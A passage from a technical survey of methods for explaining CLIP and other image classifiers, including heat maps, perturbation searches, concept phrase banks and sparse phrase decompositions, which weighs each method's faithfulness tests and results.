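Grad-ECLIP is clearly ahead on deletion for both the correct and the predicted class. On insertion it is level with CLIP Surgery for the correct class and slightly behind for the predicted class, though not by a statistically significant margin. Zhao and colleagues explain that CLIP Surgery gives nearly equal heat to the whole object, so deletion doesn't reach the most important pixels early. Insertion minus deletion is 0.137 for the correct class and 0.113 for the predicted class with Grad-ECLIP, against 0.070 and 0.051 with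 CLIP Surgery. Without the spatial weights, Grad-ECLIP's scores fall to 0.118 and 0.089, so most of its advantage comes from the channel weights.

The whole difference comes from misclassified pictures, because when CLIP classifies a picture correctly, the two targets are the same class and the two maps are identical. In a misclassified picture, a good map for the predicted class marks the evidence that led CLIP to the wrong label, so adding that evidence first should keep the accuracy low. The difference therefore doesn't show that explanations of the predicted class are less faithful. A test that measured the target class's score instead of accuracy would be fairer to explanations of mistakes.

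The gap between raw attention and the prompt-dependent methods should grow when a picture contains several objects. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) supports this for ordinary vision transformers. It removes each picture's 196 patches one at a time, once from most to least important and once from least to most, and takes the difference between the two curves. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.27 and three other methods scored between 0.34 and 0.38. On VOC pictures with two classes, rollout dropped to 0.15 while the others rose to between 0.40 and 0.46.

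Zhao and colleagues also measured how well the maps locate objects, using 12,419 ImageNet pictures with outlined objects. The hottest point of the Grad-ECLIP map lay inside the object in 89% of them, against 58% for CLIP Surgery. They warn that such tests don't measure faithfulness, and their results support this. M2IB's maps overlap with the outlined objects more than GAME's do (0.147 against 0.089), but GAME does better when deletion and insertion are combined. CLIP Surgery's maps overlap with the objects more than Grad-ECLIP's do, but its deletion score is worse. As with the cat and the cushions, the evidence a classifier uses may lie outside the object.

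A small user study tested whether the maps help people predict CLIP's behaviour. The 34 participants saw a picture with two captions and guessed which caption CLIP would score higher. They were right 67.6% of the time without the maps and 80.0% with them. Everyone did the round without maps first, so practice may account for part of the gain.

### Searching for the region that matters

Gradients estimate what would happen if the features changed slightly. A perturbation method changes the picture and measures the result. Agarwal (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Visual-Language Model Explanations*, applied an established version, "meaningful perturbation", to CLIP. It searches for the smallest region whose blurring lowers the target's probability. The search adjusts a mask $M$, which sets how strongly to blur each part of the picture, to minimise

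$$\beta_1 \lVert M \rVert_1 + \beta_2\,\mathrm{TV}(M) + \hat{y}_c(M)$$

The first term penalises the total amount of blur, the second penalises ragged masks, and $\hat{y}_c(M)$ is the model's output for the target class on the blurred picture. Agarwal optimised a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells and enlarged it to the picture's size.

For zero-shot CLIP, however, $\hat{y}_c$ was the cosine similarity between the image and the target class's prompt. In the comparison model, a trained classification layer replaced the text encoder, and $\hat{y}_c$ was a softmax probability. The zero-shot maps therefore explain a similarity score rather than a probability.

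This affects Agarwal's main finding, that explanations of zero-shot CLIP are more faithful and more tightly localised. The explanations' deletion scores were 18.5% better on images of car models and 5.4% better on images of people at work. But blurring can move a probability from nearly 1 to nearly 0, whereas CLIP's cosine similarities vary much less. If the penalties had the same strength in both cases, they had more influence on the zero-shot explanations and favoured smaller regions.

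The individual maps are still informative. On the car pictures, the zero-shot maps often marked a manufacturer or model name written on the car, which suggests that CLIP classified the cars partly from this text.

Newer perturbation methods divide the picture into regions and search for the order in which the regions matter. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, score a set of regions $X$ by

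$$F(X) = G(X) + G(U) - G(U \setminus X)$$

where $U$ is the set of all regions and $G$ is the target's score when only the given regions are visible. A set does well if it recovers the score by itself and if the score falls without it. The usual greedy search adds whichever region raises $F$ most and then tests all the remaining ones again. With 64 regions that means 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 sets.

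In each phase, PhaseWin tests all remaining regions once, accepts the best and sets aside those with much smaller gains. It then compares only a short list of strong candidates again, so the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of regions rather than to the square of that number. Gu and colleagues report that its quality is nearly the same as that of greedy search on two CLIP models.

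Greedy search has no general guarantee here. The standard guarantee requires diminishing returns, meaning that a region's contribution never grows as more regions are added. Under $F$, a region contributes as much when added first as when added last, so this condition holds only if each region's contribution is constant. Gu and colleagues prove guarantees under different assumptions about how evidence accumulates.

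A greedy ranking can also miss the best small set, because two regions may each have little effect on the target score alone but a large effect together. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* addresses this with TRACE, which draws many random sets of a fixed size, keeps those with the highest target scores and makes their regions more likely to be drawn in the next round. TRACE returns the best set it finds within its search limit, which may not be the best possible.

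The paper reports that greedy search and PhaseWin, started from such sets, beat the other methods tested, including Grad-ECLIP, on deletion and insertion. This is expected, since the searches optimise almost the same quantity that the tests measure. The searches are a good choice when the user wants a region with a demonstrated effect on the score, but they are slow. Grad-ECLIP needs about 0.02 seconds per picture, whereas RISE, an older perturbation method that covers random parts of the picture, took 6.2 seconds in Zhao and colleagues' timings.

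### Naming what the map has marked

As the dog breeds showed, even an accurate heat map may not identify the feature the classifier used. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *TextCAM* with computer-drawn scenes that contain a red or blue cube or ball. They trained two linear classifiers on the same frozen image network, one for shape and one for colour. For a picture of a blue cube, the two classifiers' Grad-CAM maps are nearly the same, and both cover the cube.

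TextCAM, which explains ordinary image classifiers, adds words to such a map by giving each channel a meaning in CLIP's space. For each channel, the method finds the training pictures that activate it most and least, and encodes both groups with CLIP. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical technique, then finds the direction $p_m$ that best separates the two groups. To explain class $c$ for a picture $x$, TextCAM adds up these directions:

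$$T_c(x) = \sum_m w_m^c\, a_m(x)\, p_m$$

Here $a_m(x)$ is the channel's average activation in the picture, and $w_m^c$ is the weight that Grad-CAM or a related method gives the channel for the class. The heat map and the words therefore share the same class-dependent weights. TextCAM then approximates $T_c(x)$ by combining a few phrase vectors from a general list, with a penalty for choosing phrases that are similar in meaning. It can also divide the channels among the chosen phrases and draw a separate map for each. For an American egret, the maps for "feathered" and "long-necked" covered different parts of the bird.

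In the cube-and-ball scenes, TextCAM returned the correct shape word for the shape classifier and the correct colour word for the colour classifier in all 100 test pictures for each. This shows that the words can distinguish two decisions based on the same part of the image. The test was easy, though, because it used six candidate words and very simple pictures. The ImageNet results are examples chosen for display.

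Zhao, Li and colleagues also trained a shape classifier on biased pictures, in which 90% of the cubes were blue, 90% of the balls red and 90% of the cylinders yellow. Switching off 175 of its 2,048 channels raised its accuracy on colour-balanced pictures from 75.7% to 84.3%. They describe this as debiasing guided by TextCAM, but they chose the channels with a separate classifier trained to recognise colours, so the gain doesn't show that TextCAM can find a bias. The explanations provide better support, because TextCAM's words shifted from colours to shapes after the change, while the Grad-CAM maps stayed much the same.

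The method's weak point is how it names channels. CLIP encodes whole pictures, so a channel's direction reflects everything that the pictures activating it most have in common. A channel that responds to beaks could end up with a direction close to "sky" or "branch". Naming channels therefore has the same problem as whole-image matching. Zhao, Li and colleagues also note that the channel weights are less stable for some transformers.

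### A phrase list for each class

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, July 2026) introduced Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), which names the evidence at each position in the image. LAD also explains ordinary classifiers. A language model first proposes 25 short phrases for the class, such as "pointy ears" and "whiskers" for "cat". Filters then remove the class name, generic words and near-duplicates.

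For each picture of the class, LAD draws a small red circle at each point of a grid, usually 7 by 7, and uses CLIP to compare each marked picture with every phrase. The circle draws CLIP's response towards that location. The similarities form a matrix $S$ with one row per position and one column per phrase. The classifier's own activations at the same positions form a second matrix, $\bar{A}$. LAD keeps $S$ fixed and looks for the non-negative matrix $W$ that best reconstructs the activations:

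$$\min_{W \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \bar{A} - S W^{\top} \rVert^2$$

Each column of $W$ is then a pattern of channels for one phrase. For a new picture, LAD keeps $W$ fixed and estimates how strongly each pattern is present at each position, which gives one heat map per phrase. It ranks the phrases by their share in the reconstruction.

This share doesn't include the class score. The target class determines the phrase list and the pictures used for fitting, but within the list, a phrase ranks high because it accounts for much of the classifier's activations. A pattern could be prominent in the picture and have little effect on the score, so Akash and colleagues test the effect separately. They insert and remove the named patterns and pass the result through the classifier's last layer. Higher is better in every column of this table. FACE is an earlier method that decomposes activations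 into unnamed patterns.

| Classifier and pictures | LAD, insertion | LAD, deletion | FACE, insertion | FACE, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| ResNet-50, scenes | 0.972 | 0.880 | 0.925 | 0.919 |
| DenseNet-121, retinas | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.980 | 0.863 |
| ConvNeXt-Small, skin lesions | 0.980 | 0.418 | 0.790 | 0.254 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.98 | 0.02 | – | – |

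The named patterns clearly affect the predictions of the first three classifiers. When Akash and colleagues let the method learn $S$ freely instead of taking it from CLIP, the deletion score on ImageNet dropped from 0.902 to 0.507, so the language-based maps help the method find patterns that affect the predictions.

However, these scores don't measure whether the names are right. Swapping the labels "whiskers" and "green eyes" would leave every score in the table unchanged, because the tests use only the patterns. Fitting the cat pictures with the phrase list for another class would check the names more directly. The evidence that the names are correct is mainly examples, such as "maple neck", which marked the neck of the guitar in several pictures.

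An explanation can be consistent and still miss the main evidence, as happened with the skin lesions. LAD's phrases mostly marked the lesion's border and the surrounding skin, but the classifier's evidence seems to lie largely in the lesion's interior, since removing the patterns those phrases named changed little.

On the vision transformer, the maps were diffuse. The map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and the map for "cold blooded", which is hardly a visible feature, marked the rock and water around a crocodile. The deletion score of 0.02 overstates the failure, because the prediction comes from the class token, which keeps its information when the patterns at the patches are removed. Akash and colleagues conclude that a version for transformers would have to use the class token's attention, which is the starting point for Grad-ECLIP.

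## Building the list of candidate phrases

A method that retrieves phrases can return only those in its concept bank, however it ranks them. If a classifier gave "wolf" a high score because of snow, but the bank lists only fur, ears and teeth, the explanation will name fur, ears or teeth.

### A bank for one picture and one class

For TEXTER, Yamauchi and colleagues compile a new bank for each combination of picture and target class. FaithTrace, the method they published in 2026, uses the same procedure:

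1. GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model, receives the class name and lists visual features that help to recognise the class in a photo. It produces about ten phrases per request, and each request includes the phrases collected so far to prevent repetition. This step supplies 100 generic phrases.
2. Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a generative image-text model, receives the picture as well as the class name and lists features visible in that picture. This step supplies 30 phrases.
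3. A clean-up step removes duplicates.

Both prompts specify phrases of one to three words that exclude the class name and describe either parts of the object or its surroundings. The sample answer for "lemur" includes "trees" and "forest" alongside "long tail" and "gray fur". Including surroundings matters for finding faults in a classifier. When a classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron, Yamauchi and colleagues used FaithTrace to retrieve "wetland habitat", a phrase that a bank of bird parts would not contain. Most training pictures of that heron show wetlands.

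If only the class name is forbidden, "because it is a feline" is still allowed as an explanation for "cat". *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) uses a stricter filter. A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first scores a picture on named concepts and then computes the class from those scores. The paper gets its concepts from GPT-3 and deletes any that are longer than 30 characters, have a similarity above 0.85 to a class name, or have a similarity above 0.9 to another concept.

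Later work keeps this design. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) asks GPT-4 for the most important features of each class and the things people most often see around it. It also drops concepts that don't respond strongly to any images in the dataset. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies a similar rule to chest X-rays, deleting a concept if its highest cosine similarity to any training image is below 0.2. Such a filter removes a lot of noise, but if the image-text model that computes the similarities doesn't recognise a feature, the filter may delete the phrase even though the classifier uses the feature.

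### Why asking for a reason is not enough

The prompt for the 30 picture-specific phrases is in effect the question "why is this a {class}?" If a user skipped the ranking and showed the answer directly, it would probably read well but wouldn't explain the classifier, because the generative model receives only the picture and the class name and has no access to the classifier's features or weights. Yamauchi and colleagues similarly say that these models are built for general understanding of images, not for explaining another model's decisions.

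Suppose one classifier recognises cats by their whiskers and another by the cushions they lie on. If both label the same photograph "cat", the prompt is the same for both, and so is the explanation, apart from any randomness in the generated text. That explanation must be wrong for at least one of them. The prompt also assumes the label is correct. If it asks what marks a husky as a wolf, the language model has to mention something wolf-like, whether or not that feature affected the score.

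The phrases are still useful as candidates because they cover details of the picture that a generic list would miss. A phrase becomes part of an explanation only when a calculation on the classifier selects it. Yamauchi and colleagues used TEXTER to explain the same prediction by three classifiers for one photograph of a Bedlington terrier. The phrases for ResNet-50 and ViT described texture, such as the silver-gray coat, while those for DINO ViT-S/8 included the sheep-like face and narrow muzzle. These differences may or may not be faithful, but asking a generative model directly could not have revealed any difference between the classifiers.

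### Larger banks for all classes

A single bank of phrases can also be used for all the classes in a dataset. Sammani and Deligiannis pooled their 4,229 ImageNet phrases across classes and removed repeats. The GPT-3 bank for ImageNet from *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* is about the same size.

In *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues (2025) use a bank more than a thousand times larger for their model, Z-CBM. They extracted about 20 million noun phrases from four collections of image captions and filtered them down to about 5 million. Comparing every pair of phrases would have taken about 200 trillion comparisons, so they checked each phrase only against its 64 nearest neighbours.

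Z-CBM approximates the image vector with a combination of phrase vectors and classifies the approximation, so its accuracy gives some indication of how much of the relevant content a bank can express. The table shows results on ImageNet with CLIP ViT-B/32, which scores 61.88% without a bank. The last column gives the SigLIP similarity between the image and the ten most heavily weighted phrases.

| Source of the bank | Phrases | Accuracy | Similarity to picture |
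|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, prompted with class names | 4,000 | 59.18% | 0.541 |
| Flickr30K captions | 45,000 | 61.52% | 0.554 |
| CC3M captions | 186,000 | 62.38% | 0.590 |
| YFCC15M captions | 2.20 million | 62.45% | 0.638 |
| CC12M captions | 2.58 million | 62.42% | 0.624 |
| All four caption collections | 5.12 million | 62.70% | 0.650 |

Accuracy levels off early, gaining only 0.32 percentage points between 186,000 phrases and 5.12 million. The banks also differ in content, since captions describe particular pictures while GPT-3 was describing classes in general. The similarity column keeps rising, but it measures how well the phrases describe the picture, so "cushions" would score well for the cat photograph.

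Caption banks also contain many names of things, and Z-CBM's filter against phrases that resemble class names is optional. For a West Highland white terrier in a coat, the top phrases included "white wheaten dog", which nearly restates the answer. "Cosy doggy jumper" was more informative. Yamaguchi and colleagues also warn that biased vocabulary in captions can end up in explanations, and recommend screening the bank for it.

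### When the class-specific content comes from the bank

A more serious problem with the small banks is that phrases written for the target class can make whole-image matching look target-conditioned when it isn't. An invented example for the photograph of a cat on a sofa shows how misleading this can be.

| Bank | Phrase | Similarity to picture |
|---|---|---|
| cat | whiskers | 0.23 |
| cat | striped fur | 0.21 |
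| sofa | cushions | 0.26 |
| sofa | armrest | 0.22 |
| submarine | metal hull | 0.14 |
| submarine | periscope | 0.12 |

With a separate bank for each class, whole-image matching returns "whiskers" for "cat", "cushions" for "sofa" and "metal hull" for "submarine". All three sound sensible, although the picture contains no submarine. If we merge the banks, the method returns "cushions" for all three classes.

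Using one shared bank of phrases for all the classes under comparison fixes this. Yamauchi and colleagues did so for pictures with several objects, merging the 130 phrases for each predicted class. In one picture, Text-To-Concept then explained "person" with "sedan shape", "dashboard" and "steering wheel", while TEXTER returned "hairstyle", "hair" and "facial expression". With a bank written only for "person", Text-To-Concept would probably have returned more suitable phrases, and its fault would have been harder to see.

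The merged bank should contain about the same number of phrases for each class, since a class with more phrases has more chances to supply the top one. It should also include picture-specific phrases for every class, not only the predicted one. Even then, it covers only features that somebody associated with one of those classes, so it would miss a photographer's watermark that happened to raise the "cat" score.

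Most of the ImageNet experiments with TEXTER and FaithTrace used a separate bank for each prediction. Comparisons between methods are still fair, because every method chose from the same phrases. But the experiments don't show that a method would select phrases about bramblings if it could also choose phrases about other finches.

### Drawing phrases at random

A random baseline measures how much of an explanation's apparent quality comes from the phrase bank. The user draws phrases at random from the same bank and scores them in the same way as the retrieved phrases. Yamauchi and colleagues include this baseline because the phrases in the bank are already meant to be relevant to the prediction, so a good score is evidence for a method's ranking only if it beats the random score.

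Random phrases from such a bank can be convincing. Of the 130 phrases, 30 describe the actual picture and the other 100 describe typical members of the class, so a random draw of three includes at least one phrase about the picture roughly 55% of the time. In some tests with TEXTER, random phrases scored as well as Text-To-Concept or slightly better.

Comparing the method's selections with random draws from both the target's own bank and the shared bank helps separate the effect of the bank from the effect of the ranking. To use invented numbers, if random phrases score 0.10 on average from the shared bank and 0.25 from the target's own bank, and the method's selections from the target's own bank score 0.30, then the choice of bank accounts for 0.15 of the 0.20 improvement and the ranking for only 0.05. Each random score should be an average over many draws, because a single draw of three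 phrases can easily score well by chance.

### Random words in CLIP's prompts

Better classification is weak evidence that the meaning of the phrases matters, as an earlier debate about CLIP shows. In 2022, Sachit Menon and Carl Vondrick proposed adding language-model descriptions to CLIP's prompts. The score for "waffle", for example, became an average over prompts such as "waffle, which has a round shape". Accuracy improved, and the descriptions that best matched the picture appeared to explain the prediction.

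Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, replaced the descriptions with random words and strings of characters, such as "foot loud" and "jmhj, !J#m". They called the result WaffleCLIP. Averaged over eight datasets, CLIP ViT-B/32 reached the following accuracies:

| Prompts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Class name only | 57.34% |
| With GPT-3 descriptions | 58.56% |
| With GPT-3 descriptions drawn at random, the same set for every class | 58.16% |
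| With random words and characters | 58.57% |

The real descriptions were slightly ahead on two other CLIP models, by 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points. Roth and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to averaging, since several variations on a prompt give a more reliable vector for the class than a single prompt. Accuracy fell when they used only the best-matching description for each class, although this should have helped if CLIP were benefiting from the details.

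The GPT-3 descriptions still helped slightly. Combining random words with a general category, such as "food" for "waffle", gave 59.47% accuracy, and adding the descriptions raised this to 60.21%.

Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, point out that every prompt in these experiments contained the class name, so even a nonsense description produced a usable variation on it. They use the class name in only one prompt, so the set for "apple pie" might be "An image of apple pie", "crispy brown crust" and "graham cracker crust". With such sets, random strings brought no gain.

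Meaningful descriptions helped if they distinguished between the likely classes. "Is a seabird" fits both an albatross and a penguin, but "sailing through the air" fits only the albatross. Ma and colleagues take the classes that CLIP ranks highest for a picture. For each class, they choose phrases that are more similar, on average, to a few example pictures of that class than to pictures of the other top classes. With at most five phrases per class, this gave 62.57% accuracy on ImageNet and 53.80% on a set of bird species. The language model's own assignment of phrases to classes, with up to 13 per class, gave 61.99% and 51.79%.

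This reply is persuasive, and its set-up is closer to a concept bank, whose phrases also leave out the class name. However, the selection needs labelled example pictures and depends on which phrases separate the classes in CLIP's space. Separating the classes is a reason to consider a phrase as a candidate, but it doesn't show that the phrase affected a particular prediction.

The WaffleCLIP result also casts doubt on using classification accuracy to check a bank. Sammani and Deligiannis compared several prompts and language models for writing descriptions and concluded that the choice makes little difference, because CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet varied only between 67.93% and 68.56%. But random words alone can change accuracy by more than this, so this test may not be sensitive enough to distinguish a good bank from a poor one.

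### Phrases that nobody can see

Language models often list facts about a class that a photograph can't show. Roth and colleagues found "a sour and spicy smell" among the GPT-3 descriptions. They also found "webbed feet" listed for Peking duck, the dish. The bank for TEXTER and FaithTrace also included non-visual facts, even though the prompt explicitly asked for visual features. Yamauchi and colleagues report that Text-To-Concept returned "distinctive ribbit sound" for a picture of an American bullfrog.

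Such a phrase can rank highly because CLIP learned from captions, and people who write about croaking and ribbiting usually post pictures of frogs, so the phrase works as another name for the class. A filter that deletes phrases with low similarity to every picture won't reliably catch it, because its similarity to frog pictures may be high. A person or a language model has to check whether a photograph could show what each phrase describes. Behaviour is harder to judge than sound. For the same picture, TEXTER returned "croaking near water", which a photograph could partly show, but this one had no clear sign of water.

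### Signs that a phrase is missing

Yamauchi and colleagues give two warning signs that a bank doesn't cover the relevant features: uniformly low similarities and unstable rankings.

A low similarity is hard to judge on its own, because CLIP gives even good matches values of only 0.2 to 0.3. The user should compare it with the values the same bank produces for images that its phrases describe well. If the best phrase scores barely higher than the rest, the bank probably contains no suitable phrase.

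A user can test whether the ranking is stable by rewording the phrases or cropping the image slightly differently, since either can change the similarities. Deleting phrases doesn't test stability, because the remaining ones keep their order. TEXTER already compares the phrases with six crops of its synthetic image and averages the results, so a user can check whether the same phrases rank highest in each crop.

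A more direct sign is a negative influence score for even FaithTrace's top phrase, which means that the class score falls as the image's features move towards that phrase. In that case, no phrase in the bank supports the class by this measure. Yamauchi and colleagues found a few such cases for every classifier they tested and attribute them to the limited bank.

All of these signs can fail when the bank contains some of the evidence but not the most important part. In the husky example, a bank without "snow" would still contain "fur" and "pointed ears". Both match the picture well, rank consistently and raise the "wolf" score, so none of the signs would show that "snow" is missing.

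More phrases reduce this risk but add noise. For specialised pictures, such as retinal scans, adding terms from the field is better than enlarging a general list. A user who suspects a particular cause, such as snow, a watermark or a hospital's label on an X-ray, should add it to the list by hand and run the ranking again.

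## Splitting CLIP's class score into concepts

When CLIP is the classifier, phrases and classes already share one space, so an explanation in words needs no aligner. CLIP's score $s_c = 100\,(v\cdot u_c)$ is a scaled dot product of the image vector $v$ and the class vector $u_c$, so splitting either vector into parts also splits the score. Classification by description splits the class vector, SpLiCE and Z-CBM split the image vector, and EZPC splits both.

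### Averaging over descriptions of a class

Classification by description, which Menon and Vondrick introduced in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models* (2022), is the source of prompts such as "waffle, which has a round shape". Leaving out the factor of 100, a class's score is the average similarity between the picture and the class's prompts:

$$s_c = \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{d \in D_c} v\cdot u_d$$

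Here $D_c$ is the set of descriptions for class $c$, and $u_d$ is the text vector of description $d$. The explanation is the list of terms in the sum. In one example, plain CLIP mistook an airliner for an albatross. The new classifier chose "airliner", and its terms for "albatross" showed that the image matched the features of a bird poorly.

Menon and Vondrick call the model "explainable by construction", because it cannot reach a score without computing the terms. The terms do determine the score, but they are hard to interpret because every prompt contains the class name. Menon and Vondrick included the name because the meaning of a description can depend on the class. A mouse's "long tail", for example, is shorter than an elephant's "short tail". But including the name means that "tiger, which has a long tail" can score well on an image of a tiger whose tail is out of sight. Suppose that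 "tiger" alone has a similarity of 0.270, the prompt with stripes 0.290 and the prompt with the tail 0.275. The two descriptions look almost equally important, but subtracting the similarity of "tiger" alone leaves 0.020 for the stripes and 0.005 for the tail.

The terms also explain a new classifier that uses descriptions, rather than CLIP with its usual prompts. On ImageNet with ViT-B/32, Menon and Vondrick report 62.97% accuracy with descriptions and 58.46% with bare class names, so the two classifiers must disagree on at least 4.5% of the images.

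The random-word experiments of Roth and colleagues cast doubt on whether the descriptions' meaning caused this improvement. Better evidence for the descriptions comes from categories that CLIP had never seen, such as the game Wordle, which became popular after CLIP's training ended. Menon and Vondrick retrieved all their Wordle pictures using descriptions that don't depend on the name, while plain CLIP retrieved none of them and returned keyboards. They also found that the classifier favoured Western weddings, partly because GPT-3 had listed "a groom wearing a tuxedo". Adding alternatives such as a kimono or a dashiki, a West African garment, raised accuracy on weddings from other cultures. The wording of a description can therefore affect the decision, although these results don't show that it did so for any given picture.

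### Matching descriptions to parts of the picture

A description such as "a long, forked tail" concerns a small part of the picture, but classification by description compares it with the whole picture. *Interpretable Zero-Shot Learning with Locally-Aligned Vision-Language Model* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called LaZSL. It takes 60 to 90 random crops of the picture and discards those that resemble the whole picture less than average. For each class, it then uses optimal transport to match the remaining crops to the descriptions so that their total similarity is as high as possible.

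With $M$ descriptions, we can write the resulting class score as

$$\psi_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_i \omega_{ij}\,\big(\theta\, p_i\cdot u_j + (1-\theta)\, v\cdot u_j\big), \qquad \sum_i \omega_{ij} = 1$$

where $p_i$ is the vector of crop $i$, $u_j$ is the vector of description $j$, and $\omega_{ij}$ is the share of description $j$ that the matching assigns to crop $i$. The second term in the brackets brings back the whole picture, with a weight of 0.2. The class affects both the descriptions and the matching, so the explanation can point to a different part of the picture for each class.

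A match between a crop and a description doesn't show that the feature is in the image. LaZSL gives every description the same total weight, so if the tail is hidden, it must still match "a long, forked tail" to some crop. It must also match every remaining crop to some description, even if the crop shows only background. The similarity of the pair gives some indication, but LaZSL also keeps the class name in each prompt, so any crop of the bird will match all the bird's descriptions fairly well.

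Chen and colleagues report that LaZSL averages 66.8% accuracy on five datasets with ViT-B/32, compared with 64.8% for classification by description and 64.9% for WaffleCLIP, the random-word version. The gain is largest for bird species, where small details matter, at 56.5% against 52.7%. This supports matching at the level of parts, but these figures measure only classification accuracy. Running LaZSL with random words would show how much of its gain depends on what the descriptions mean.

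In their results, the earlier 4.5-point gain from classification by description shrinks to 0.9 points on ImageNet. The method again reaches 63.0%, but plain CLIP now reaches 62.1%, presumably because it received a full prompt instead of the bare class name.

### Writing the picture as a sum of phrases

*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) splits the image vector and keeps the class prompt unchanged. SpLiCE looks for a few common words and two-word phrases whose weighted vectors add up to the image vector.

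CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space, a separation known as the modality gap. Adding text vectors with positive weights therefore cannot reproduce an image vector well. SpLiCE first subtracts the average image vector from the picture's vector and the average phrase vector from each phrase, then rescales the results to length 1. If we call them $z$ and $q_k$, the weights $w_k$ solve

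$$\min_{w \ge 0}\; \Big\lVert \sum_k w_k q_k - z \Big\rVert^2 + 2\lambda \sum_k w_k$$

The first part measures the error. The second part, scaled by $\lambda$, pushes most weights to zero and typically leaves 5 to 20 phrases with nonzero weights. Bhalla and colleagues rule out negative weights because the opposite of a concept like "tiger" usually has no clear meaning.

The method assumes that CLIP's vector for a picture is roughly the sum of the vectors for its contents. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by placing two ImageNet pictures in opposite corners of a blank canvas and approximating the canvas's vector with a weighted sum of the two pictures' vectors. The best weights were nearly equal, as expected, but the resulting sum had a cosine similarity of only 0.76 to the canvas's actual vector. The assumption is a useful approximation, with a noticeable error even for two separate pictures.

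Z-CBM, the method of Yamaguchi and colleagues, works similarly but with a bank of millions of phrases, too many for one regression. It proceeds in three steps:

1. Retrieval: find the 2,048 phrases whose vectors are most similar to the image vector.
2. Regression: find weights for these phrases that reproduce the image vector, with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero.
3. Classification: add up the weighted phrase vectors and choose the class whose text vector is most similar to the sum.

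The regression penalty reduces repetition. For the terrier in a coat, ordinary regression ranked both "wheaten terrier mix" and "white wheaten dog" near the top. Across pictures, the average similarity among the top ten phrases was 0.74 with ordinary regression and 0.56 with the penalty.

Neither method uses the class to compute the weights, so the weights describe the image in the same way whichever class is chosen. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) presents SpLiCE's weights as an account of what CLIP "sees" in an image. For ImageNet's monarch butterflies, SpLiCE often returns "lilac flowers", and Bhalla and colleagues confirmed that nearly half of the validation pictures contain purple flowers. This does not show whether flowers raise the score for "monarch butterfly".

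A user study of SpLiCE has the same limitation. Participants compared explanations of 20 correctly classified pictures. Bhalla and colleagues report that participants preferred SpLiCE to two other methods on relevance to the picture and on informativeness, and that both differences were statistically significant. They say SpLiCE also did better on relevance to the prediction, but don't list that difference as significant.

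### From the weights to the class score

Multiplying each weight by the phrase's similarity to the class turns the description into an explanation for that class. For Z-CBM, the score splits exactly into

$$s_c = 100\sum_k w_k\,(q_k\cdot u_c) \;+\; 100\,(v-\hat v)\cdot u_c, \qquad \hat v = \sum_k w_k q_k$$

where $q_k$ now stands for the phrase's original text vector. The last term is the part of CLIP's score that the phrases fail to reproduce.

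This invented example applies the multiplication to the cat on the sofa. SpLiCE's centred phrase vectors could produce similarities like these, and the phrases account for the whole score.

| Phrase | Weight | Similarity to "cat" | Contribution to "cat" | Similarity to "sofa" | Contribution to "sofa" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cushions | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| tabby | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
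| living room | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Total | | | 0.27 | | 0.24 |

"Cushions" has the largest weight whichever class the user asks about. After the multiplication, "tabby" ranks first for "cat" and "cushions" for "sofa".

Without centring, the multiplication has much less effect. Ozdemir and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.69 between different phrases in their ImageNet bank, with a standard deviation of 0.07. If the cosines between class names and phrases are similar, every weight is multiplied by roughly the same number. A phrase with a weight of 0.40 then stays ahead of one with 0.30 unless the class's cosine with the second phrase is at least a third higher. The margin avoids this problem because the similarity that all phrases share cancels in $q_k\cdot(u_c-u_r)$.

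Z-CBM allows negative weights, which make the difference more striking. For its correctly classified West Highland white terrier, the top entry was "NOT maltese dog terrier", where "NOT" marks a negative weight, here −0.433. Both breeds are small white dogs, so the phrase is probably quite similar to both class names. If the similarity is 0.85 for "West Highland white terrier" and 0.95 for "Maltese", the phrase lowers the correct class's score by 0.37 and the rival's by 0.41. The top entry therefore lowers the predicted class's score, and supports that class only in comparison with the Maltese.

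With SpLiCE, the class's score also includes a term that belongs to no phrase. To return to CLIP's space, SpLiCE adds the average image vector $\mu$ back to the weighted phrases, which adds $\mu\cdot u_c$ to the score before the final rescaling. This term favours some classes over others for every picture and doesn't cancel in the margin, so a complete explanation should list it in its own row.

The part that the phrases fail to reproduce can be large. Bhalla and colleagues found that SpLiCE's reconstructed vectors were often no closer to CLIP's originals than reconstructions from random vectors, although SpLiCE's classified pictures much better. They interpret this to mean that the phrases capture the meaning of the picture and miss only non-semantic noise. This may be partly true, but correct classification shows only that the classes stay in roughly the right order. If the missing part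 affected the score for "cat", it was part of the decision, even if we consider it noise. Users can compute that part for their target class and show it beside the phrases.

An experiment on photographs of celebrities gives direct evidence that the weights control the reconstructed score. When Bhalla and colleagues set the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero, accuracy at recognising glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at recognising gender fell only from 97% to 96%. The experiment changed the reconstruction, not the photographs, so it doesn't show how CLIP would respond to the same photographs without the glasses.

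### Comparing two lists of phrases

Sammani and Deligiannis's mutual-knowledge method lists phrases for the picture and phrases for the class, then looks for those that appear in both lists.

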